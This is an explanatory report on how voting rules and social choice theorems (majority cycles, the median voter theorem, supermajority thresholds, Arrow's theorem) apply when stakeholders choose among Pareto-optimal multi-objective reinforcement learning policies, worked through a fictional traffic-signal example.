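# Voting on which Pareto-optimal AI policy to run: what social choice theory allows and rules out

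## What is chosen when policies are Pareto-optimal, and why is a vote needed?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act when success is measured in several ways at once. A traffic-light controller, for instance, may have to keep cars moving, streets quiet and pedestrians safe. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action, or a mix of actions, in each situation. Usually many policies are worth considering, because faster traffic means less quiet or less safety, and the people who live with the result disagree about which trade-off is right. One proposal is to have the machine work out the set of sensible policies and let those people choose among them by vote. Social choice theory, the study of how many people's preferences can be turned into one decision, provides voting rules for this choice and theorems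 about what no voting rule can do.

### Rewards with several parts

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (so many cars waiting at this junction, an ambulance coming from the north). The system takes an action, here a setting of the lights, and the action together with chance determines the next state. The system then receives a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is one number, whereas here it is a list of numbers, one for each objective. A policy's return is the total it can expect over time on each objective, so the return is a list too:

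V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the list of rewards from one step, γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all random outcomes.

When returns are single numbers, either one policy is better or the two tie, but when returns are lists with one number per objective, each policy may be better on a different objective. One policy dominates another when its return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of returns that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve. Researchers across the field use these same definitions. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies them to AI models trained on several objectives, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to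 teams of cooperating agents.

Dominance can rule out dominated policies, but it cannot rank two policies on the Pareto front that have different returns. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of the returns (0,10), (5,5) and (10,0), among which there is no clear winner without further information.

A better algorithm could not rank the policies on the Pareto front, because each one is the right choice for some possible person. A utility function turns a list of returns into one number, and the usual minimal assumption is that this number rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the front as the set of policies that are best for at least one such function. Ranking them therefore means deciding whose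 preferences count, and the decision process contains no information about that.

The simplest utility function uses linear weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one and state how much each objective counts:

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃

Linear weights are convenient but often wrong, because a fixed weight cannot capture a cost that rises disproportionately. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the example of a device that ages disproportionately fast the more often it transmits. Similarly, a resident may not mind traffic noise until it wakes the children. Besides easy arithmetic, linear weights have the advantage, as Hayes and colleagues point out, that it makes no difference whether somebody judges a policy by each single run or by its average over many runs. With other utility functions, the two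 ways of judging can favour quite different policies. For example, one commuter's employer may tolerate a late arrival if the monthly average is acceptable, while another's may fine every late arrival.

A Pareto front can have infinitely many points. Luo and Pappas show that, for a standard class of problems with finitely many states and actions, the front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces. Its corners are policies that never randomise, and the points along its edges come from mixed policies, which here randomise with fixed probabilities in just one state. For complex problems with several agents, *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the true set as generally intractable and uses a finite approximation. People therefore vote on a finite shortlist of policies that somebody has picked, rather than on the whole front, and the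 choice of shortlist can affect the result.

### Deciding before or after learning

A developer can avoid having to choose among Pareto-optimal policies by fixing a utility function before learning starts. The system then learns a single policy, the best one for that function.

Hayes and colleagues think this is a poor way to make important decisions. In their example, an engineer working on a water reservoir sets a large penalty for a flood, a reward for electricity and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, then adjusts the numbers until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer sees only the policies that the tried numbers happened to produce, and the effects of changing the numbers are hard to predict, since doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity. The more serious problem is that, by tuning the numbers, the engineer has decided how much flood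 risk a certain amount of power is worth, which was a decision for somebody else, in this case a government.

Two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both fast and smoothly, support the claim that tuning misses good policies. The first study combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found policies better than the published ones. This is modest evidence, since it covers one machine part and involves no stakeholders, but it shows that a designer can be satisfied with a policy while better ones remain undiscovered.

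The alternative is to learn many policies and choose later. Hayes and colleagues use the term decision support for the case where a person picks directly from the set without writing down a utility function. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) give the example of a seriously ill patient who wants a high chance of cure and few side effects. The patient could hardly state an exact exchange rate between the two for every hypothetical case, but would find it much easier to choose among the treatments that exist. Reymond and colleagues stress a practical benefit as well. Because the front does not depend on anybody's preferences, a decision maker who changes their mind can switch to another policy without retraining the system.

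Choosing among policies after they are learned does not help if the objectives are wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller for part of a city, with pollution as one objective. A map of pollution under the learned policies shows high levels around a school. The remedy is to split the objective into overall pollution and pollution in sensitive places, then learn a new set of policies. If residents had voted before the map was drawn, they would have been choosing among policies that were not designed to spare the school.

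The discussion so far has assumed that one person, or something that acts like one, chooses the policy. That assumption fails for the reservoir, where farmers downstream want water stored for the dry season, while people on the shore want a steady level and no floods. Hayes and colleagues leave that choice to a collective decision by a local council or government.

### What changes with many stakeholders

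In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for a system that is supposed to respect all its stakeholders, meaning its users and everyone else its decisions affect. The objectives must include every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all stakeholders' interests.

One route would be to fix in advance a utility function that represents everybody. They expect this to be very difficult in practice, and they worry that the function would reflect average preferences and leave out minority views. The other route, which this report examines, is for the system to learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies and for the stakeholders to choose one by consultation or vote. They note that this takes time and is subject to the limits of voting that social choice theorists have studied at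 length. They describe the proposal in about a sentence and don't specify a voting rule.

How much the time needed for a vote matters depends on the system. A traffic controller runs for months or years, and the city can reuse the learned policies for a second vote, so a few weeks of consultation seem acceptable. Voting each time is not feasible for an assistant that has to strike a balance in the middle of a conversation. The limits of voting are harder to dismiss, since allowing more time does not remove them.

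### Optimal in objectives, or optimal for people

"Pareto-optimal" has two easily confused meanings in this setting, and Vamplew and colleagues describe the set-up behind each. In the first, designers give each stakeholder one component of the reward, which stands for how well things go for that stakeholder. A policy is then Pareto-optimal if it cannot be made better for one person without making it worse for another, which is what economists mean by the term. In the second, designers use shared objectives, such as speed and safety, and give each stakeholder a personal utility function over them. The algorithm then computes the Pareto front over the objectives, without yet taking anyone's preferences into account. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a society of this second kind, in which all agents share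 one list of rewards and differ only in their weights.

A policy can be Pareto-optimal in objectives even when every stakeholder prefers another policy. Suppose there are two objectives and two policies, with returns (10,0) and (6,6). Neither policy dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal in objectives. Now suppose one group of stakeholders weights the objectives .5/.5 and another weights them .4/.6. The (10,0) policy is worth 5 to the first group and 4 to the second, while (6,6) is worth 6 to both, so everybody prefers (6,6). Only someone who put more than .6 of the weight on the first objective would prefer (10,0), and neither group does.

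If every stakeholder's utility rises with every objective, then a policy that dominates another in objectives is better for every stakeholder. Deleting the policies that are dominated in objectives therefore never removes one that is Pareto-optimal in utilities. The remaining set may still contain policies that every stakeholder would trade for some other policy, and a voting rule should at least not elect one of those.

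Computing the front in utilities from the start is difficult because the designers would have to know the utilities. It would also require one objective per stakeholder, and so a great many objectives. Vamplew and colleagues report that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers two to four.

The gap can be worse than in the small case above. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) studies lending rules with German credit data. It starts with rules that are Pareto-optimal in two statistical measures, the accuracy of the predictions and the equality, across social groups, of approval rates for applicants who would repay. It then scores the same rules on the lender's expected profit and on how borrowers' utilities compare across groups. Scored this way, the rules cover a small and often suboptimal region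 of what is possible, and optimising the utilities directly yields a much richer front. Accuracy is only a stand-in for what lenders and borrowers get out of a loan, so utilities need not rise with the measured objectives, and an algorithm that discards a "dominated" rule may be discarding a good one. The paper recommends computing the front in utilities and showing all of it to the stakeholders, who then decide jointly. But it models fairness as the utility of a single social planner, so somebody must still choose a theory of justice before the front can be computed.

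### A traffic-signal controller with three groups of residents

In a fictional example with simple numbers, a city wants a new traffic-signal controller and scores it on speed, quiet and safety, where higher is better. The controller can run policy A, B, C or D, or a mix of them. The 100 residents who can vote fall into three groups, and the members of each group have the same preferences.

Group 1 has 40 voters, who give speed, quiet and safety weights of .5, .4 and .1. In the same order, the 35 voters in group 2 use weights of .1, .5 and .4, and the 25 voters in group 3 use .4, .1 and .5. The value of policy A to group 1 is .5 × 9 + .4 × 5 + .1 × 1 = 6.6, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

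| Policy | Speed | Quiet | Safety | Utility to group 1 (40 voters) | Utility to group 2 (35 voters) | Utility to group 3 (25 voters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal in objectives. Each policy's three scores add up to 15, as do the scores of any mix of the policies, and a policy that dominated one of the four would need a higher sum. The three groups' utilities also add up to 15 in every row, so by the same argument the four policies are Pareto-optimal in utilities. The example is designed so that no option can be ruled out before the vote. The residents agree on all the facts but still disagree about which policy to run.

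Some researchers have treated each objective as an agent and applied a voting rule to pick a compromise. Hayes and colleagues reject this under the heading "Objectives are not agents". They argue that voting rules exist to balance the interests of people, and that one objective may be far more important than another or interact with it in ways that ballots cannot represent. In the example, giving speed, quiet and safety one ballot each produces a tie, with one first place each for A, B and C. The tie would be the same if all 100 residents belonged to group 1.

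### Counting the ballots

The residents therefore vote, using a voting rule, which is a procedure that turns their ballots into a chosen policy or a ranking of the policies. For now, we leave out D and suppose the city offers only A, B and C. Based on the table, the 40 voters in group 1 rank them A, B, C, the 35 in group 2 rank them B, C, A, and the 25 in group 3 rank them C, A, B.

Under plurality, the rule most people know from elections, the policy with the most first-place votes wins. A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25, so the city runs policy A.

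The Borda count uses each voter's full ranking. A policy gets one point for each policy ranked below it on a ballot, so with three options, a first place gives two points, a second place one and a last place none. Policy A gets 80 points from group 1 and 25 from group 3, for a total of 105. Policy B gets 40 from group 1 and 70 from group 2, for a total of 110. Policy C gets 35 from group 2 and 50 from group 3, for a total of 85. The city therefore runs policy B.

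The two counts use the same ballots. A has more first places than B but also more last places (35 against 25), and plurality ignores last places while Borda penalises them. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding whether it is worse to pass over the largest group's favourite or to impose a policy that more than a third of the residents like least. The Pareto front can't settle this, because A and B are both on it. The city can't delegate the choice of rule as a technical detail either. If the software team picks plurality because it is easy to implement, the engineers have again made part of a decision that the vote was supposed to take away from them.

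Both rules compare all the policies at once. Another approach is to compare them two at a time by majority vote. A policy that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, and where one exists it has an obvious claim to be the group's choice. But with three policies, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case there is no Condorcet winner.

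## Is there a policy that a majority prefers to every other?

None of A, B and C is a Condorcet winner. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins that vote by 65 to 35. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B wins by 75 to 25. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C wins by 60 to 40. Whichever of the three policies the city runs, at least 60 of the 100 residents prefer the same alternative to it.

This is a majority cycle. It arises even though each resident ranks the three policies consistently, because a different pair of groups forms the majority in each comparison. A fairly small change would break the cycle. If 11 members of group 3 moved A above C, A would beat C by 51 to 49 and become the Condorcet winner.

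Putting D back on the ballot also produces a winner. D is every group's second choice, and it beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25. Under plurality it would get no votes, since nobody ranks it first. A, B and C still form a cycle, but the cycle doesn't affect the result if the city has agreed to run the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

Whether a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist depends largely on the number of objectives, because that number determines how many ways the residents can disagree.

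### With two objectives, the middle voter decides

Suppose the city measures only speed and safety, and residents weigh them in the same proportion as before. If each group's two weights sum to one, group 2 now puts .20 on speed, group 3 puts .44 and group 1 puts .83. Policy C scores 5 on speed and 9 on safety, and now dominates B and D, while A scores (9,1). Suppose the engineers also find a new policy that scores (7,8).

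For a voter who puts weight w on speed, the difference in utility between policies x and y is

w(x₁ − y₁) + (1 − w)(x₂ − y₂)

As w rises from 0 to 1, this quantity changes at a constant rate, so it can pass through zero only once. In order of their weight on speed, the residents are the 35 in group 2, the 25 in group 3 and the 40 in group 1. Any two policies swap order at most once along this line, so if group 3 prefers one policy to another, everyone on at least one side of group 3 agrees. Group 3 and either side together form a majority, with 60 or 65 votes. The majority therefore ranks the policies as group 3 does, with (7,8) first, then (5,9), then (9,1), so its ranking can't be cyclic.

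Group 3 is the smallest of the three groups, and it decides everything because it stands in the middle.

Economists call this condition single-crossing. It holds when voters can be lined up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the same side of everyone who prefers the other. The median voter's favourite is then the Condorcet winner, a result that Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, traces to work by Roberts in 1977 and Grandmont in 1978. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several other conditions already in use either imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it. A Condorcet winner can exist even when single-crossing fails for the electorate as a whole. De Donder gives conditions under which one exists when single-crossing holds only within each of several groups, as it might if drivers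 and cyclists had quite different kinds of utility function.

For voters whose utility functions are not linear, a different condition does the same work. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each voter has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With two objectives the Pareto front is a curve, so its policies do have a natural order, from fastest to safest. Preferences along the curve are single-peaked if two things are true:

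- The front bulges outward. It does so whenever the city may use mixed policies, because mixing two policies achieves every return on the straight line between them, and a policy below that line would not be on the front.
- Residents have convex preferences, meaning that they find a mix of two policies at least as good as the worse of the two.

The proof takes a few lines. Take three policies on the front, x, y and z, with y between the other two. Because the front bulges outward, y lies on or above the straight line from x to z, so some mix m of x and z is no better than y on either objective. It follows that

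u(y) ≥ u(m) ≥ the smaller of u(x) and u(z)

No resident, then, puts the middle one of three policies strictly last. Ties aside, that is the same as being single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 what follows for majority voting. Compare the median voter's favourite with any safer policy. The median voter opposes the change, and so does everyone whose favourite is faster still, which makes a majority. The same reasoning defeats any faster policy. This is the median voter theorem. (Choosing the median favourite has the further merit that nobody gains by misreporting their own, and Saporiti proves that this holds under single-crossing too.)

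Convexity is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. Someone who walks slowly may need at least 20 seconds to cross the road. A compromise of 12 seconds delays her when she drives and is still too short for her to cross, so she may well prefer either extreme.

Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. Suppose the city refuses to run lights that randomise, and the available policies score (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). None dominates another, but the middle one lies below the line joining the other two. Three voters who put weights of .8, .55 and .2 on speed each rank a different policy last, so their preferences aren't single-peaked under any ordering of the policies. The preferences are still single-crossing, and the first choice of the voter with weight .55 beats each other policy by majority. Saporiti uses an example with the same rankings to distinguish the two conditions.

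Both conditions let voters hold only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings. Ten policies can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Once the policies have fixed positions on a line, only 512 of those rankings are single-peaked, and a set of single-crossing preferences can contain at most 46 different rankings.

### With three objectives, almost every policy can lose

With three objectives, the front is normally a surface, and residents can differ in more than one direction. Even then, the argument from the previous section would work and the median resident would decide if everybody's weights lay along a single line, so that knowing how much a resident cares about speed told you how much they care about quiet and safety. The weights of the three groups in the example do not lie on a line.

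The city can mix its policies, so it has far more than four options. The full front is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners and D at its centre, because D has the same return as an equal mix of the three. Running A and B five times in twelve each and C twice in twelve gives a return of (5,6,4). This mix is worth 5.3 to group 1, 5.1 to group 2 and 4.6 to group 3, while D is worth 5 to each group. D, which beat A, B and C, therefore loses to this mix by 75 votes to 25.

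The three groups' utilities always add up to 15, so the vote resembles dividing a cake. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) uses the cake to introduce the problem. However a group of selfish people divides it, some other division would benefit all but one of them. In the city, any two groups form a majority, and from any point inside the triangle, two groups can find a move that benefits both at the expense of the third. On the edges, A beats every other mix of A and B, B beats every other mix of B and C, and C beats every other mix of C and A. This means each corner also loses to another corner, so every policy on the front loses to some other policy on it.

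In 1967, the economist Charles Plott identified a condition that a policy must meet to survive every majority vote. He assumed smooth utility functions, an odd number of voters, and a policy that is exactly one voter's favourite and lies away from the boundary of the feasible set. The remaining voters must form pairs whose members most want to move the policy in exactly opposite directions. Any small move that benefits one member of a pair then harms the other, and the voter whose favourite is the current policy also opposes it, so the move cannot win a majority.

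Variations on the theorem don't make the requirement much easier to meet:

- McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, replaced individual voters with a continuous spread of them. For every cone of directions, the share of voters who pull into the cone must equal the share who pull into the opposite cone.
- Matthews (1980), in *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria*, derived similar symmetries for policies on the boundary of a convex feasible set.
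- Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, describe the case of Euclidean preferences, where voters simply prefer whatever is closer to their favourite point. In two dimensions, a Condorcet winner exists only if some voter's favourite is a median in every direction, so that every line through it has at least half the voters on or to each side of it.

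Real populations will hardly ever be this symmetrical. In *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, Kramer (1973) examined the known conditions that guarantee a stable majority choice when preferences are smooth and convex. He found that even very modest differences of taste violate these conditions, and thought that in practice they were probably little weaker than complete unanimity.

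When the symmetry fails, majority voting can cycle through the whole policy space, not just a small region near the middle. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, with Euclidean preferences and no Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. His 1979 paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the Euclidean assumption and required only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide, even in a small region. Almost all points then generally belong to a single cycle, and exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's boundary. In 1978, Norman Schofield reached related conclusions for smooth utility functions and gave conditions under which the chain becomes a continuous path. Jeffrey Banks corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs in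 1995.

A chain of this kind takes only two votes in the city. Suppose D is running and somebody proposes tossing a fair coin between A and B, which returns (5,7,3). Groups 1 and 2 gain, so it passes 75 to 25. Then somebody proposes A itself. Groups 1 and 3 prefer it to the coin toss, so it passes 65 to 35. The city has moved from D to A by two majority votes, although D beats A in a direct vote. Similar pairs of votes lead from D to B and from D to C, so whoever controls the proposals can obtain any of the three.

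The example doesn't meet McKelvey's assumption, because the 40 members of group 1 have identical preferences. But McKelvey obtained similar results for any rule under which one side always wins when the players split into two camps. The example follows such a rule if each group is treated as one player, because any two groups can outvote the third.

Some chains of majority votes lead to policies that are Pareto dominated. A city that allows votes only on policies on the front cannot end with one that is worse than another on every objective. But if the front is Pareto-optimal only with respect to the objectives, and not residents' preferences, a chain could still end at a policy that every resident would trade for another one.

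### How much disorder to expect

*Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) reports that some political scientists believed these theorems made a science of politics impossible, while others were much less alarmed. The theorems prove that chains exist, but not that anybody will find one or that it will be short.

Grofman and Feld support the calmer view with geometry. They use the "yolk", introduced by McKelvey, which is the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half the voters on or to each side of it. With Euclidean preferences, a policy beats every other policy that lies more than two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. A single vote can therefore move the outcome outward by at most two yolk radii, and reaching an extreme result takes a long series of votes. Nine voters evenly spaced around a ring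 have a small yolk, so the outcome drifts slowly. If there are only three voters, at the corners of a triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, so it does little to limit the drift. In a consultation, a few disciplined blocs therefore make extreme outcomes easier to reach than many residents with scattered opinions do.

Voters may also ignore small improvements. Crès and Tvede study people who support a change only when they clearly prefer it and otherwise stay with the current policy. For each policy, they measure the largest angle between a voter's best direction of change and any other direction the voter would clearly welcome. For ordinary convex preferences, this angle can reach 90 degrees. If it stays below 45 degrees for all voters, some policy survives every majority vote, however many dimensions there are. In two dimensions, the limit is 60 degrees.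 Uncertainty about what each policy would do can keep the angle below the limit. With Euclidean preferences in two dimensions, it is enough that voters can locate each policy only to within somewhat more than 7% of its distance from their favourite.

A similar reluctance would keep D from being outvoted in the traffic example. No mix of policies gives two groups as much as 5.5 each, so if residents support a change only when they gain at least half a point, no majority will form against D. It is hard to say whether half a point is a large threshold, since D is worth 5 to everybody and the best policy for any group is worth 6.6. This kind of stability also favours whichever policy is already running, because other policies near D would survive too if they were in place.

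### Requiring more than half the votes

A more direct remedy is to require more votes to replace the current policy. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 how many are needed, as Crès and Ünver (2005) explain in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. His result applies when the options form a closed, bounded and convex set in n dimensions and voters have continuous and convex preferences. If a challenger then needs more than a share n/(n+1) of the votes to win, there is always some policy that no challenger can beat. No lower threshold guarantees this in every case.

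A lower threshold can fail, for example, when three voters' favourite policies are the corners of a triangle. From any point inside, two of the voters gain if the policy moves towards the side that joins their favourites. Two thirds of the voters therefore always want a change, and only a rule that requires more than two thirds to agree will stop them.

With k objectives, scores on all but one are enough to describe each policy on the front, which leaves k − 1 dimensions. If the front bulges outward, convex preferences remain convex in this description, by the same mixing argument used for two objectives. The threshold is therefore one half for two objectives (matching the median voter theorem), two thirds for three, three quarters for four and 90% for ten. Crès and Ünver note that constitutions and company charters very rarely require more than about 70%.

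The guarantee has a price, which is that several policies may be unbeaten at once. In the triangle example, once the threshold reaches two thirds, every single point in the triangle is safe. The traffic groups have unequal sizes, so the same thing happens there in stages, again with the whole front open to proposals:

| Votes needed to replace the current policy | Policies on the front that are safe |
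|---|---|
| More than 50 | None |
| More than 60 | A |
| More than 65 | A, B and every mix of those two |
| More than 75 | Every policy on the front |

A two-thirds rule belongs in the third row. Only groups 1 and 2 together have enough votes to change the policy, and they cannot both gain once the city runs A, B or a mix of them. Which of these policies the city keeps depends on its starting policy and who made the first proposal. Group 3 no longer has any influence. D can still be defeated under this rule, because 75 voters prefer (5,6,4) to it. If a change required more than 75 votes, the consultation could not replace whatever policy the engineers installed.

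Lower thresholds are possible with stronger assumptions about the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that cycles can occur under any rule short of unanimity if preferences are unrestricted. They show that a 64% rule eliminates all cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough, which requires one condition on individual preferences and another on how they are distributed. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, generalise the result and show that no other policy can beat the mean voter's favourite under a 64% rule.

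Linear weights satisfy the condition on individual preferences. For any two policies, a straight cut through the space of possible weights separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The condition on the distribution excludes populations that fall into separate clumps. In the simplest case, the voters' weights are spread evenly over a convex region of n dimensions, and the largest share of voters who can oppose the mean voter's favourite is

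1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ

The reason is geometrical. The mean voter is at the region's centre of gravity, on the side of the cut that supports the policy. Any side that contains the centre of gravity has at least (n/(n+1))ⁿ of the region's volume, so the opponents have at most the rest, which is 50% for two objectives (n = 1), about 56% for three and 58% for four. This maximum never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, however many objectives there are, which is the source of the 64% figure.

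The traffic example shows why clumping matters. Averaging the weights of all 100 residents gives .335 for speed, .36 for quiet and .305 for safety. A voter with these weights would choose A, with B a close second. But 60 residents would replace A with C, which is more than the 56% that the formula allows for an evenly spread population. A would survive a 64% rule here, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this for three separate blocs. Before relying on such a rule, a city would want to know whether its residents' priorities vary gradually or fall into separate blocs.

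### How often cycles occur

The theorems above establish what can happen, but estimating how likely it is requires assumptions about how people form their preferences.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied people who rank the possible answers of a language model, but the mathematics applies to options of any kind. Each voter has a strict ranking, drawn independently of everyone else's. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In a more general version, called the Luce model, every option has a weight, and each voter builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next option with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed positive bounds. With three or more voters and n options, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

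1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty very quickly as the list of options grows.

A cycle among some of the options need not matter, because another option can still beat them all, as D beat A, B and C. But Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of voters, the probability of having any Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of options grows, even when one option has a much larger weight than the others. Suppose there are three voters and a favourite ten times as heavy as each rival. A given rival has only about a 2% chance of ranking above the favourite for at least two of the voters, but among a thousand rivals, about 23 can be expected to do so.

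This is a poor model of a vote among Pareto-optimal policies. It fixes the number of voters and lets the number of options grow, whereas a city has thousands of voters and a handful of policies. On a short fixed list whose Luce weights all differ, adding voters pushes the chance of a cycle towards zero, because the option with the higher weight becomes ever more certain to win each head-to-head vote. The larger problem is that the model treats the options as unrelated, when a resident who likes one policy on a front will usually like its neighbours. With two objectives and linear weights, a cycle is impossible however many policies there are. The theorem seems a better guide to open-ended lists, such as the answers a chatbot might give, than to a shortlist of traffic controllers.

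Liu and colleagues simulated all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three options, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. That figure counts every division equally, including many that no real population would resemble.

Evidence from actual votes is limited. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle that Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in real data in 2001, which shows that cycles can occur in practice but not how often. Crès and Tvede, by contrast, start from the impression that majority voting works strikingly well in practice, and repeat the economist Gordon Tullock's 1981 question, "Why so much stability?" They also mention several studies in which cycles become less likely when voters can be indifferent between options.

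Another possible answer is that people disagree in fewer ways than the number of issues suggests. Crès and Ünver report work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal on roll-call votes in the United States Congress, where two dimensions almost always account for between 80% and 95% of the variation. Two dimensions would keep Greenberg's threshold at two thirds, though the median voter theorem still wouldn't apply because it requires a single dimension. But members of Congress have parties and ideologies that link their opinions on different issues, which residents weighing speed, quiet and safety at their own junction may lack.

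Stable outcomes are weak evidence that cycles are rare, because most elections record only first choices. When A won under plurality, the first choices did not show that 60 residents preferred C to A. The city can avoid this problem by asking residents to rank all the policies. With four policies on the shortlist, six head-to-head counts will then show whether a Condorcet winner exists. If there is none, the city will need another rule, or perhaps a lottery, to choose a policy.

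## What does Arrow's theorem rule out when every option is Pareto-optimal?

A majority cycle is a defect of one voting rule, so the city might avoid it by using another. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a good voting rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all.

The rules he studied take each voter's ranking of a fixed list of options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form:

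- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must give a result whatever rankings the voters submit. If ties are allowed, one voter can rank three policies in 13 ways, so three voters can produce 2,197 combinations.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every voter strictly prefers one policy to another, the group's ranking does too.
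- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others think.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two policies depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails the second, as the cycle among A, B and C shows.

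The Borda count fails the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It elected B with 110 points to A's 105. Suppose 10 members of group 1 switch from ranking the policies A, B, C to ranking them A, C, B. B drops to 100 points and A wins, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

Arrow's independence condition keeps the options fixed and lets voters' preferences change. He illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the votes are cast, which has caused confusion ever since because that example removes an option while preferences stay the same.

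Needing only one policy, rather than a full ranking, doesn't help the city much. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner or a set of acceptable options.

### How the conditions produce a dictator

A standard proof uses decisive groups. A group of voters is decisive if the final ranking puts one policy above another whenever all its members do.

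The first step shows that a group that gets its way on one pair of policies when everybody else disagrees gets its way on all pairs. Suppose the city ranks A above B when group 1 prefers A and everybody else prefers B. By independence, it must do so whenever opinion on A and B divides this way. Now let group 1 rank the policies A, B, C, and let everybody else put B first, with A and C below it in any order. The city ranks A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above C. Only group 1 was certain to prefer A to C, so by independence the city ranks A above C whenever group 1 does, whatever the others think. Repeating the argument with other policies gives group 1 its way on every pair.

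The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more voters always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are decisive together, and the residents cast their actual ballots (ABC, BCA and CAB for groups 1, 2 and 3). Groups 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, so the city ranks B above C. If the city also ranks A above C, which only group 1 prefers, then by the first step group 1 is decisive alone. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only group 2 prefers B to A, so by the first step group 2 is decisive alone.

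By the Pareto condition, all 100 residents together are decisive. Splitting the decisive group again and again leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

### What changes when rejected policies are removed

Arrow's theorem still applies in full if the engineers remove only the policies that are dominated in objectives. Its proof needs only three policies that voters may rank in any way, and any ranking of A, B and C is possible before anyone knows the residents' weights. For instance, a resident with weights of .6 for speed, .1 for quiet and .3 for safety ranks them A, C, B, an order that none of the three groups has. The residents might even all have the same ranking.

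Suppose the city, once it knows the rankings, also removes every policy that all residents rank below the same alternative. The Pareto condition then never applies, because residents never all agree on which of two remaining policies is better. Fewer combinations of ballots are possible, too. Three groups can rank three policies without ties in 216 ways, and only 102 of these leave all three on the list.

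Arrow's conditions, read literally, can now be satisfied. The city could announce the ranking A, B, C whatever the ballots show. This rule never produces a cycle, ranks each pair of policies independently of preferences about a third, and has no dictator, but it makes the vote pointless.

A further condition is needed to exclude such rules, namely that for any two policies, some set of ballots would put the first at least level with the second. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson proved what happens when this condition replaces Pareto and the other conditions stay. Only three kinds of rule remain:

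- The group's ranking follows a dictator's strict preferences.
- It reverses the strict preferences of one voter, an inverse dictator.
- It declares all options tied, always.

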